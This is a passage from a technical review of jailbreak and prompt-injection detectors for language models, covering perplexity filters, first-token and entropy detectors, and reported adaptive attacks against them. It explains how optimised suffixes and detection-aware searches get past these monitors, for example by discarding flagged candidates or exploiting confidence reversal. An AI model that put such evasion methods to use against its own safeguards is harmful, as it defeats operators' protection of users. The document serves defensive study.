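| String | Attack loss | Log-perplexity | Sum at $\lambda=0$ | Sum at $\lambda=0.5$ | Sum at $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 9 | 0.2 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| B | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

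With no weight on perplexity ($\lambda = 0$), the attacker picks A, which is the most effective string but also has the highest perplexity. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the attacker picks B, and at $\lambda = 2$ picks C, which reads well but hardly ever works. A filter with a log-perplexity threshold of 6 blocks A and lets B and C through, so only B is useful to the attacker. If B didn't exist, no choice of $\lambda$ would help, so the defender needs to know whether strings like B exist and how long it takes to find one.

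Minimising the sum also wastes some effort on lowering perplexity that is already below the threshold, since the filter passes a log-perplexity of 5.9 just as it passes one of 3. The attacker can instead minimise the attack loss alone and discard every candidate the filter would flag.

### Why text is hard to optimise

In image recognition, where researchers first studied attacks of this kind, adding a second goal rarely makes the attack much harder. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, and can use the gradient (how the loss changes with each pixel) to adjust every pixel at once to reduce the loss. According to Jain and colleagues, one gradient evaluation can be enough to fool an image classifier, whereas attacks on language models need thousands.

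Tokens are discrete, so replacing one is a large change. A gradient gives only an estimate of which token to swap in, because it is based on infinitesimally small changes. The algorithm therefore has to try many swaps and measure the result of each. It can't try every possible string, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ strings of 20 tokens.

Requiring low perplexity makes the attacker's search harder, because the probability of a token depends on its neighbours. For example, a text might contain "New York" when "Los Angeles" would work better for the attack. Changing one word at a time first produces "Los York" or "New Angeles", both of which are less probable than either city's name. A search that accepts only improvements therefore gets stuck at "New York", even though a better string with equally low perplexity is two word changes away.

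### The case for the filter

Jain and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023, using a weighted sum equivalent to the one above and an attacker who knew everything about the filter. As they raised the weight on perplexity, GCG's success rate dropped quickly, until adding the suffix worked no better than sending the harmful request alone. At the largest weight where the suffix still helped, nearly all the attacks passed the filter on whole-text perplexity, but only 20% passed the windowed filter.

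The claim that a windowed filter blocks about 80% of detection-aware attacks comes from this result. But even before filtering, those attacks were about as weak as no attack at all, and the filter had the high false positive rate described earlier.

The attacker could do better by shortening the suffix, which leaves fewer improbable tokens for a windowed filter to detect. Cutting it from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of attacks that passed a filter with 10-token windows from 17% to 32%. Cutting it to 5 tokens brought no further gain.

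These pairs of figures give the rates of success and evasion separately, but an attacker needs the same string to achieve both. If success and evasion were independent, about 17% of the 10-token attacks would achieve both. They probably aren't independent, because the two goals conflict strongly, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 32%.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimisers of the time weren't particularly effective even against this simple defence. They thought this might change, and didn't claim that the defence would hold against better optimisers.

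### A stronger attack on the filter

Boreiko and colleagues tested better algorithms. Their scorer is a bigram model, which estimates the probability of a token from the preceding token alone. It divides the number of times the pair occurs in the training text by the number of times the first token occurs, after adding 1 to the count of each pair so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens is then

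$$\mathrm{PPL}_2 = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

The exponent is 1/7 because eight tokens make seven pairs. The window slides along the text, and the limit for each window is 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this very lenient limit so that 99.9% of real text would pass.

The study tested five attack algorithms on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The figures below are average success rates for four of the five. PRS randomly changes a suffix and keeps the changes that help, while PAIR has a language model rewrite the request in ordinary prose.

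| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The filter stopped the two gibberish attacks almost completely when they did not adapt to it. Once they discarded candidates that the filter would flag, they regained most of their success. PRS still did far better than attacks designed to produce readable text, so the filter gave attackers no reason to abandon gibberish.

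PRS's strings met the limit while remaining far from ordinary prose. On Llama 2 7B, their median bigram perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just inside the limit. Their median perplexity under Llama 2 itself, in the same windows, was still about 56,000.

The filter did lower PRS's success rate on that model, from 82% to 63%. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the bigram filter also raised the median number of arithmetic operations per attack from $3.4 \times 10^{16}$ to $5.2 \times 10^{16}$. When Boreiko and colleagues instead used Llama 2's own perplexity over windows, as Jain and colleagues had done, the median rose to $2.3 \times 10^{17}$, because the search had to run the large model on every candidate. The success rate was 62% with either filter.

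On a processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second, those three amounts of computation take roughly 6, 9 and 39 minutes. This might discourage an attacker who needs a new string for each of a million targets, but hardly any attacker who has a single valuable target.

Boreiko and colleagues say that the low success rates in Jain and colleagues' paper create "a false sense of security". They argue that a filter that only slows the search hides the model's weakness without removing it. The criticism is fair about the optimiser, but the two experiments also used very different thresholds. Jain and colleagues' filter rejected 8.9% of harmless prompts, while Boreiko and colleagues' was set to reject 0.1% of ordinary text, so we would expect the first to be harder to pass.

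Boreiko and colleagues' results support this reading. When they tightened the limit so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, they could hardly get PRS above a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. A strict filter can therefore stop most of these attacks if the operator is willing to reject one harmless text in twenty. But attacks made under the tighter limits still worked against most of the other models the team tried them on.

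The limit may wrongly reject messages from some users more often than from others. Nearly all of a set of harmful requests passed in English, but after translation, 29% exceeded even the lenient limit in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, although none did in Chinese or Korean. These rejections were unrelated to the requests being harmful, so harmless messages in the same languages would presumably be rejected about as often. The harmless prompts used to check the limit also averaged only 30 tokens, so they contained far fewer windows that could exceed it than a long email would.

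*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on prompts that waste the operator's computing power by making a model produce extremely long responses. These prompts are neither injections nor jailbreaks, but the filter scores them in the same way. With a threshold that flags 1% of real user prompts, the filter caught every successful prompt from a version of the attack that ignores fluency, but 68% when a language model helped to compose the prompts. Raising the false positive rate to 5% increased that 68% to 94%.

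### Adapted attacks on agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of an adapted indirect injection attack. It uses 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool's output, such as an email or a product review, contains an instruction for the agent to do something harmful with another tool. An attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool, which takes less judgement to determine than whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

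The plain instructions worked in 56% of cases on an agent built on Vicuna 7B and in 9% on one built on Llama 3 8B. Zhan and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the original tool outputs containing these instructions. The filter therefore could not flag any of them, so its failure to catch them is not evidence of how well a perplexity filter works.

The test shows how much an attacker can add without being caught. Zhan and colleagues attached an optimised string to each instruction, using an algorithm that builds the string from left to right and favours tokens that fit what came before. (The algorithm is called AutoDAN, a name it shares with a different algorithm.) Choosing tokens in reading order avoids much of the "Los York" problem, because the algorithm never swaps words in the middle of a sentence. The success rate rose above 50% on both agents, and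 the filter flagged about 1% of the attacks.

On Llama 3, the attacker's success rate thus rose from about one in eleven to more than half, while the strings stayed under the threshold that the plain instructions had already met. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had full access to the agent and the filter, and they didn't measure false alarms. A stricter threshold might have caught more of the strings, but it would also have had to let through the reviews and emails the agent was meant to read.

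## Detectors that read the first token of the response

A jailbreak in fluent English gets past a perplexity filter because the filter scores only the wording of the input. The target model's probabilities for the first token of its response, however, depend on whether a refusal or an answer is likely to follow. Several detectors read those probabilities before the user sees any text. The detection rates below come from tests on jailbreaks and toxic requests, so they do not directly apply to prompt injection.

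### Why refusals show up early

Refusals tend to start with one of a few words, such as "Sorry" or "Cannot", while compliant answers tend to start with others, such as "Sure" or "Here". So the probability distribution over the first token gives a rough estimate of how likely the model is to refuse.

The probability that a response starts with a refusal can reveal a jailbreak even when the jailbreak works. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of one in a million as the first token after a question about pasta, and one in a hundred after a jailbreak. The model will still answer the jailbreak about 99 times out of 100, but "Sorry" is 10,000 times as probable as it was after the pasta question.

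Hu and colleagues compared this estimate with their earlier method of counting refusals, using 100 benign and 100 toxic prompts to Llama 2. At a false positive rate of 1%, counting the refusals in 100 responses caught no toxic prompts. Llama 2 apparently refused some benign prompts every time, so no toxic prompt could have a higher count. The logit of "I", a first word that usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot", has no such ceiling and caught 31% of the toxic prompts.

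### MULI

Hu and colleagues' full detector, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), uses every token in the vocabulary instead of one. It first converts each token's probability at the first position into log-odds:

$$f_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

It then rescales each $f_i$ to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training prompts, and adds up the rescaled values $\tilde f_i$ with a weight for each token:

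$$\text{score} = b + \sum_i w_i \tilde f_i$$

A token with a positive weight counts as evidence that the prompt is toxic. Hu and colleagues find the weights by sparse logistic regression on prompts that people have labelled toxic or benign. This method minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes most of the weights close to zero. The penalty helps avoid fitting chance associations, since there are tens of thousands of tokens and only 5,082 training prompts. Removing it modestly lowered the true positive rate at 1% false positives, from 81.2% to 77.9%.

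The logarithm mattered much more. When Hu and colleagues used plain probabilities, the same rate fell to 1.1%. If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.000001 to 0.001, the change is negligible next to the changes in more common openings, but in log-odds it is a rise from −13.8 to −6.9.

The trained weights only partly match the refusal explanation. "Unable" and "Cannot" were in the top 1% of all weights, but "Sorry" ranked where weights are usually close to zero. One likely reason is that refusal words tend to become more probable together, so the penalty tends to keep a few and drop the rest.

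The ToxicChat test set, drawn from prompts that people sent to a chatbot, contains 362 toxic prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about four or five false alarms, MULI caught 154 of them (42.54%) and LlamaGuard caught 19 (5.25%). A detector that used only the logit of "Cannot" caught 8.29%, so most of MULI's advantage came from combining many tokens.

MULI had an advantage because it had learned from other ToxicChat prompts, whereas LlamaGuard ran with its default instructions. This explains only part of the gap. When Hu and colleagues trained MULI on a different collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, it still caught 33.4% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts at the same false positive rate. MULI did less well when trained on ToxicChat and tested on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where it caught 31.3% of toxic prompts, compared with 66.9% for a detector trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M itself. OpenAI's moderation service caught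 63.7% on the same test, so MULI's lead over a good separate classifier can be small.

MULI's performance also depends on the model whose logits it reads. At a 0.1% false positive rate on ToxicChat, it caught 46.1% of toxic prompts with Llama 2 13B, 38.7% with Vicuna 13B and 28.7% with Llama 3 8B. Hu and colleagues found that MULI worked better with models that were more resistant to human-written jailbreaks, and they expect it to work poorly with models that have weak safety training. MULI still caught 9.4% with GPT-2, which has had no safety training, so some of the signal must come from something other than refusals, perhaps because certain topics make certain opening words more likely.

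The 362 toxic prompts included 91 jailbreaks, but none of these was written to evade MULI. Hu and colleagues say they did not test MULI against adversarial attacks.

### Single-pass detection

MULI's score depends on which words are probable. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a detector that instead uses how the probability is spread across tokens. They observed that after a harmless prompt, one or two tokens usually have nearly all the probability, whereas after a jailbreak more tokens have a substantial share.

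The detector records the surprisals of the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions of the response, which gives 250 numbers per prompt. It passes these to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, in this case successful jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Despite the method's name, the model has to generate four tokens before it can compute the distribution for the fifth. The software can still stop the response before the user sees it.

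OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, so Candogan and colleagues used those five tokens at 25 positions for OpenAI's models. The table combines their results across types of attack and types of harmless prompt.

| Model | Jailbreaks tested | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,100 | 99.8% | 0.04% |
| Vicuna 13B | 875 | 93.7% | 11.8% |
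| Llama 3 | 70 | 94.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 250 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 91.2% | 13.3% |

The detector is nearly perfect on Llama 2, but on Vicuna and the OpenAI models it flags about one harmless prompt in ten, which is too many for most services.

Candogan and colleagues conclude that the classifier also needs training examples of the type of attack it will face, but not of the exact attack. On Vicuna, a classifier trained only on GCG prompts caught 98% of new GCG prompts and none of the AutoDAN prompts. One trained only on AutoDAN prompts caught 98.5% of those and none of the GCG prompts. Detection transferred better between related attacks. A classifier trained on PAIR prompts caught 84% of prompts from another method in which a language model writes the jailbreak. The researchers note that retraining takes only a few seconds, but an operator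 can retrain only after someone has found examples of the new attack.

Harmless prompts unlike those in the training data also caused false positives. The Vicuna classifier flagged 67.6% of a set of coding tasks when its training included no examples of them, and 8.6% after training on 200 examples. The Llama 2 classifier flagged only 0.2% without any such examples.

In another experiment, Candogan and colleagues added a sentence to harmless prompts asking Vicuna to begin its response with a fixed affirmative phrase. The model complied 96.5% of the time, and the share of prompts flagged fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. They consider this an advantage because it makes harmless prompts easier to separate from attacks, but it also means that one sentence in the input moved many scores across the boundary. They did not test whether the same request would help a jailbreak, so the size of that risk is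 unknown.

Candogan and colleagues tested a detection-aware version of GCG on Llama 2. It optimized for both a harmful answer and a response token distribution close to the average for harmless prompts. Ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 300 steps, but the modified attack never succeeded within 500. They suggest that the two goals conflict because a harmful answer is inherently unnatural for the model.

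However, the modified attack was optimised for a harder goal than necessary. By the measure it used, individual harmless prompts differed from the average by 0.03 to 0.62, and ordinary GCG prompts by 0.2 to 0.5. Ordinary attacks were already within the harmless range, so reducing the difference further would not necessarily help them evade the detector. A real attacker would try to get past the classifier's boundary, which this test did not optimise for.

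### Acceptance and refusal anchors

"Sure" and "Sorry" can also serve as fixed reference points, or anchors. In *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to make each word more probable as the first token of the response. The result for each word is a gradient, with one number for each parameter.

The method starts with ten unsafe and ten safe example prompts. It finds the parts of the model where the gradients for unsafe prompts resemble each other but differ from those for safe prompts. For a new prompt, it measures how closely the gradients in those parts match the unsafe reference, once for "Sure" and once for "Sorry". It flags the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. Computing the gradients of the two token probabilities requires access to the model's parameters and an extra calculation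 for each prompt. In Chiniya and colleagues' tests, the extra calculation delayed the first token by 13 to 18 milliseconds.

An earlier method, GradSafe, uses only "Sure". Chiniya and colleagues report that adding "Sorry" roughly halves the false positives, but it did so on only one of their test sets. On XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, the false positive rate fell from 7.11% to 3.33%, while the true positive rate fell from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, the false positive rate rose from 1.55% to 2.54%, and the true positive rate rose from 66.4% to 72.7%. If the first condition stays the same, adding a second cannot increase the number of flags. Something else must therefore have changed on ToxicChat, such as the threshold for "Sure", so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second anchor.

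When the method flags a prompt, the software writes the opening of a refusal and the model continues from there. The response therefore starts as a refusal, whatever sampling settings the operator uses. This does not protect against prompts that the detector misses.

### Free Jailbreak Detection

Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), by Chen and colleagues, flags a prompt if the first-token confidence, the probability of the most likely first token, is below a threshold. After a request for a recipe, a model might give "Here" a probability of 0.95. After a jailbreak, it might give "Sure" 0.55 and "I" 0.40, because compliance and refusal are both likely. A threshold of 0.8 would separate these two prompts.

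The score does not depend on which word is most probable, so the detector may not flag a plainly harmful request that the model refuses with high confidence. This matters little, because the model refuses the request anyway.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why jailbreaks might lower confidence. Safety training may keep refusals probable even when the model complies. Jailbreaks may also be unlike the text the model learned from, or may draw the model's attention away from the rest of the input. The experiments do not distinguish between these hypotheses.

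FJD makes two changes to the raw confidence. First, it puts a short, general instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant," before the user's prompt. This tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. When Chen and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input influenced Vicuna 7B's first token, the instruction had more influence with harmless prompts than with jailbreaks. They think jailbreak text draws some of the model's attention away from the instruction.

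An instruction can improve detection even if it doesn't mention safety. On Llama 2 7B under AutoDAN attacks, the AUC was 0.887 without an instruction, 0.961 with an instruction to think step by step, and 0.962 with an instruction to give a response that promotes safety.

Because the model answers the prompt with the instruction included, the software needs to run the model only once. Processing Chen and colleagues' harmless prompts took 396 seconds with FJD and 394 without it. However, the instruction changes the responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answer quality, the model's win rate rose from 9.4% to 19.6%, while its score on another such test, Arena-Hard-Auto, fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

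### Temperature scaling

The second change addresses models that are extremely confident about almost every prompt. On Llama 2 7B, one harmless prompt had a first-token confidence of 0.9999777 and one jailbreak had 0.9999807. The jailbreak ranks as more harmless, by a difference of only 0.000003.

FJD therefore divides every logit by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

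$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between logits, which spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. FJD uses the scaled probabilities only for its score, so they do not affect the text the model generates.

Scaling lowers the confidence for every prompt, but it is useful only if it also changes how the prompts rank by confidence. Chen and colleagues show that the ranking can change, using an invented example in which prompt A produces the logits 10, 9 and 1, and prompt B produces 10, 8 and 8.

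| Prompt | Logits | Probabilities at $\tau=1$ | Probabilities at $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.0001 | 0.618, 0.375, 0.007 |
| B | 10, 8, 8 | 0.787, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 |

The model is more confident after prompt B at temperature 1, but more confident after prompt A at temperature 2. If A is harmless and B is a jailbreak, a detector that flags low confidence has no threshold at temperature 1 that catches B without also flagging A. At temperature 2, a threshold of 0.6 separates them correctly.

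To see why the order changes, let $d_i$ be the gap between the largest logit and each of the other logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by its largest term gives

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i e^{-d_i/\tau}}$$

Prompt A has one close competitor, with a gap of 1, and one distant competitor, with a gap of 9. Prompt B has two competitors, each with a gap of 2. At temperature 1, the sum is 0.368 for A and 0.271 for B, because A's close competitor contributes more than both of B's combined. At temperature 2, the sums are 0.618 and 0.736. Raising the temperature increases the contribution of distant competitors, so confidence falls faster for a prompt with many moderately likely openings than for one with a single strong alternative. The two prompts have equal confidence at a temperature of about 1.45. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, each prompt would have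 a single gap, and temperature could never change which prompt had the higher confidence.

For the two Llama 2 prompts above, raising the temperature to 1.25 lowered the harmless prompt's confidence to 0.9998197 and the jailbreak's to 0.9998046, which put them in the right order. Chen and colleagues explain that jailbreaks spread the remaining probability more evenly, as in prompt B, so a temperature above 1 should help.

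FJD's results do not always fit this explanation. The best temperature for each model, chosen using training data that includes jailbreaks, was above 1 on four of the six models, but it was 0.35 on Vicuna 13B and 0.79 on Guanaco 13B. FJD therefore needs examples of attacks to set the temperature, whereas a plain confidence threshold can be set without them.

### Where the signal reverses

Under AutoDAN attacks, FJD's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.96. The next table compares FJD with first-token confidence without the added instruction. The temperature is tuned in both columns.

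| Model | Confidence alone | FJD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 |

On Vicuna 13B, confidence alone had an AUC of 0.047, meaning that in about 95% of random pairs of a jailbreak and a harmless prompt, the model was more confident after the jailbreak. Temperature scaling did not cause this reversal, since the AUC was also low (0.162) on Vicuna 7B, which was tested without scaling or the instruction.

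The reversal follows from how AutoDAN works. It searches for a prompt that makes a chosen affirmative opening as probable as possible. The first-token confidence is the largest probability in the distribution, so it is at least as large as the probability of the attacker's chosen first token. If that token has a surprisal of $L$, then, at temperature 1,

$$\text{confidence} \ge e^{-L}$$

If the response's first token has a surprisal of 0.05, the first-token confidence is at least 0.951. To get past a perplexity filter, an attacker needs an injection that works on the model and also reads like ordinary text, and these goals conflict. When the detector uses first-token confidence instead, a successful search can find an injection that both works on the model and evades the detector.

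This does not always happen, because whether a confidence counts as low depends on the model's confidence on harmless prompts. On Llama 2 7B, that confidence can exceed 0.9999, so a jailbreak that raises the probability of its chosen opening to 0.98 still looks suspicious. That probably explains why jailbreaks still ranked as more suspicious than harmless prompts on Llama 2, while the ranking reversed on Vicuna.

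Flagging high confidence instead would catch AutoDAN's prompts but miss those from AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write readable jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, the same score had an AUC of 0.902 for AdvPrompter's prompts. For GCG prompts, the score ranked in the wrong direction on Vicuna 7B, with an AUC of 0.030, but in the right direction on Guanaco 7B, with an AUC of 0.964.

Most of the improvement comes from the added instruction. On Vicuna 7B, the instruction alone raised the AUC for AutoDAN from 0.162 to 0.786, while scaling alone raised it only to 0.171. But the instruction can also make detection worse. For AdvPrompter on Vicuna 13B, FJD lowered the AUC from 0.902 to 0.722.

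FJD can also raise many false alarms despite a high AUC. For AutoDAN, Chen and colleagues report true positive rates of 68% to 96%, with false positive rates of 10% to 44%. They do not report how many jailbreaks FJD catches at a false positive rate of 1%.

Perplexity filters often detect gibberish prompts better than FJD does. For GCG prompts on Vicuna 7B, the perplexity filter had an AUC of 0.986 and FJD had 0.725. But for cipher prompts on the same model, FJD had an AUC of 0.863, while the perplexity filter rated the attack prompt as less suspicious than the benign one in nearly all pairs. The two detectors fail on different attacks, so running both would leave attackers fewer easy ways to evade detection.

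Chen and colleagues also replaced the written instruction with a learned one, a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to any words. They trained the vectors so that the model puts all its probability on one token after a harmless prompt and spreads it evenly after a jailbreak. Training on GCG and AutoDAN prompts raised the AUC for AutoDAN on Vicuna 7B from 0.796 to 0.997. The AUC rose less for attacks absent from the training data, from 0.863 to 0.931 for cipher prompts and from 0.799 to 0.858 for handwritten ones.

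### A detection-aware attack on FJD

The attacks so far did not account for FJD. Chen and colleagues ran a version of GCG that searched for suffixes with FJD's instruction in place, so that the chosen opening would be probable under the conditions in which FJD measures confidence. They tested the resulting suffixes on Vicuna 7B.

| GCG attack on Vicuna 7B | FJD's AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 0.725 |
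| Detection-aware, full access to Vicuna and FJD | 0.476 |
| Detection-aware, transferred from Llama 2 | 0.902 |
| Detection-aware, transferred from Guanaco | 0.889 |

With full access, the attack made FJD slightly worse than random guessing. FJD easily detected attacks developed on another model and then used on Vicuna, even more easily than ordinary GCG prompts developed on Vicuna itself. A likely reason is that a suffix developed for Llama 2 makes the attacker's opening very probable on Llama 2 but less so on Vicuna, so Vicuna's confidence in its first token stays low.

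The figures for transferred attacks are encouraging for an operator whose model is private. But they come without success rates, and attacks that are easy to detect may also rarely work. A low AUC also does not show how many prompts both jailbreak the model and evade the detector. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with full access can break FJD, and suggest keeping the detection method secret.

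### Results on newer models

FJD's main results come from Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, which all date from 2023. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, using GCG and AutoDAN prompts developed on the older models. FJD had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.94 on Llama 3 and 0.94 to 0.96 on GPT-3.5. Transferred attacks were easier to detect on Vicuna, so these results do not show how well FJD would detect an attack optimised directly on Llama 3.

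The newest models in the other studies date from 2024. Detection did not steadily improve or decline from one model generation to the next. Single-pass detection worked better on Llama 3 than on Vicuna, though the Llama 3 test had only 70 attacks. It had a high false positive rate on GPT-4o-mini. MULI caught fewer toxic prompts with Llama 3 8B than with Llama 2. Chen and colleagues warn that FJD does not perform consistently well on all models because they differ in their sensitivity to prompts.

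Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token they generate belongs to the reasoning, which may open in much the same way for every prompt. An operator would have to either measure the first token of the final answer, after the model has done most of its computation, or collect new data on how the reasoning begins.

### What carries over to indirect injection

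None of these four studies tests indirect injection, which Chiniya and colleagues leave to future work. The instruction hidden in the invoice email described earlier gives the model no reason to refuse, and neither does an injected request to forward an email, which is a normal task for an assistant. Such a request is harmful only because of who made it, and safety training on forbidden topics does not teach a model to refuse it. A detector based on refusal words would mainly catch injections that ask for something the model would refuse from anyone.

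These detectors can also miss an injection whose effect appears later in the response. A summary of an email may begin with "Here" whether or not the email contains an injection, and a false payment instruction may appear a hundred tokens later. The first-token distribution can then be almost the same in both cases, leaving almost no difference for MULI or FJD to measure.

One of MULI's errors illustrates both problems, although it did not involve an injection. The prompt asked whether two texts contained the same names and told the model to answer only yes or no. Someone had put an obscene sentence into one of the texts, an academic's biography, and ToxicChat labelled the prompt toxic. MULI's score for this prompt was among the three lowest for all the toxic prompts in the test. Hu and colleagues found that several of MULI's misses were very long prompts with a small amount of harmful content.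 Documents with injections look similar.

First-token confidence is not specific to refusals, so it might still help when an injection changes how the response begins. Suppose an agent would normally start a summary, but an injection tells it to call the email tool. If the model starts the tool call with probability $q$ and the summary with probability $1-q$, and each has only one possible first token, the confidence is the larger of $q$ and $1-q$.

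| Probability of the attacker's action | First-token confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 |

Confidence is low only when the two actions are about equally likely. An injection that nearly always works has the same high confidence score as one that nearly always fails, so a detector that flags low confidence would miss the most dangerous injections. An attacker who improves an injection until it works reliably would also make it harder to detect.

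A supervised detector is more likely to work when the operator knows how responses should begin. If an assistant's only job is to label messages "spam" or "not spam", any other opening is suspicious, and a method like MULI could learn this from examples. It would still miss an injection that makes the assistant choose the wrong label. A general assistant's responses can properly begin in thousands of ways, so the operator would need examples covering many tasks and types of injection. Single-pass detection failed to transfer between GCG and AutoDAN, which suggests that the examples would have to be varied.

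The model starts a new response after each tool result, so false alarms would accumulate over an agent's task, as they do over the windows of a long document. At a false positive rate of 1% per step, a task with 20 independent steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. At the 12.9% rate that Chen and colleagues report for FJD on Llama 2 7B under AutoDAN, the chance would be 94%.

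## Entropy across the response and signals from hidden states

A detector that reads only the first token of a response can miss an injection whose effect appears later. Other detectors could read more of the response or examine the internal computation that produces the token probabilities. The research on longer stretches of the response covers jailbreaks, while much of the work on internal signals covers prompt injection.

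### SENTRY

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, describe SENTRY, a jailbreak detector that scores the first ten tokens of the response. They expected a safety-trained model's token predictions to have low entropy when it answers a harmless question, and also when it refuses a harmful one, because refusals use stock phrases. They expected higher entropy after a successful jailbreak, because it leads the model into text that its training discouraged or rarely contained.

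Some uncertainty is trivial, such as whether to write "Here is" or "Here's". SENTRY therefore gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. To find the importance of token $x_i$ in a sentence $s$, it removes the token and measures how similar the shortened sentence is to the original:

$$r_i = 1 - |\,\text{similarity}(s,\; s \text{ without } x_i)\,|$$

Dividing each $r_i$ by the sum of all of them gives weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. The score is the weighted average of the tokens' surprisals:

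$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\, \big(-\ln p(x_i \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})\big)$$

Suppose a response has four tokens with surprisals of 0.1, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.1, and the third token has a weight of 0.7 while the others have 0.1 each. The plain average is 0.45, but the weighted average is 1.08 because the model assigned the lowest probability to the token with the most weight.

Rubenbauer and colleagues call this a measure of entropy, but their formula uses the surprisal of the tokens the model produced. In their experiments, the model always chose the most probable token, so each surprisal is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence at that position. SENTRY therefore extends first-token confidence to ten positions.

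The researchers started with 250 tokens and found that ten worked about as well. On Llama 3 8B, jailbreaks averaged a score of 0.45 with 250 tokens and 0.44 with ten, while harmless prompts averaged 0.13 and 0.15. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarter of scores. The researchers did not go below ten because they checked whether a jailbreak had worked by searching the response for refusal phrases, which requires at least a few words. The score itself might work with fewer tokens.

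### Results and limits of SENTRY

The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the threshold so that three quarters of the harmless prompts scored below it. Setting it this way requires no examples of attacks, but SENTRY then flags a quarter of those harmless prompts.

| Model | Average score, harmless | Average score, jailbreaks | Recall | Precision |
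|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.42 | 94% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.44 | 100% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 1.22 | 98% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.74 | 98% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.59 | 77% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 8B | 0.12 | 0.81 | 68% | 82% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 33% | 70% |

The last three models also answered most of the plain harmful requests, and their recall figures appear to count those as attacks.

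SENTRY caught more jailbreaks than a small version of LlamaGuard on every model except Vicuna. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught all of them and LlamaGuard caught half. However, LlamaGuard was also given only the first ten tokens of each response, and Rubenbauer and colleagues say it needs much more text. SENTRY's importance weights helped on some models. On Llama 3 8B, a plain average of the surprisals also caught every jailbreak, but its precision was 53%, compared with 72% for the weighted average. On Vicuna, the plain average did better than the weighted one, with a recall of 60%.

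Rubenbauer and colleagues call SENTRY "attack-agnostic", but the 50 jailbreaks in their test put different harmful requests into the same template, with a second template for Llama 2. The test therefore shows only that SENTRY detects those two templates.

The threshold may not hold for other harmless prompts either. The researchers scored about 2,000 more prompts on Llama 3 8B and concluded that the averages from the original 50 generalise fairly well. But the average for prompts that the model answered rose from 0.15 to 0.24, which is above the original threshold of 0.21. That threshold would flag roughly half of the new prompts.

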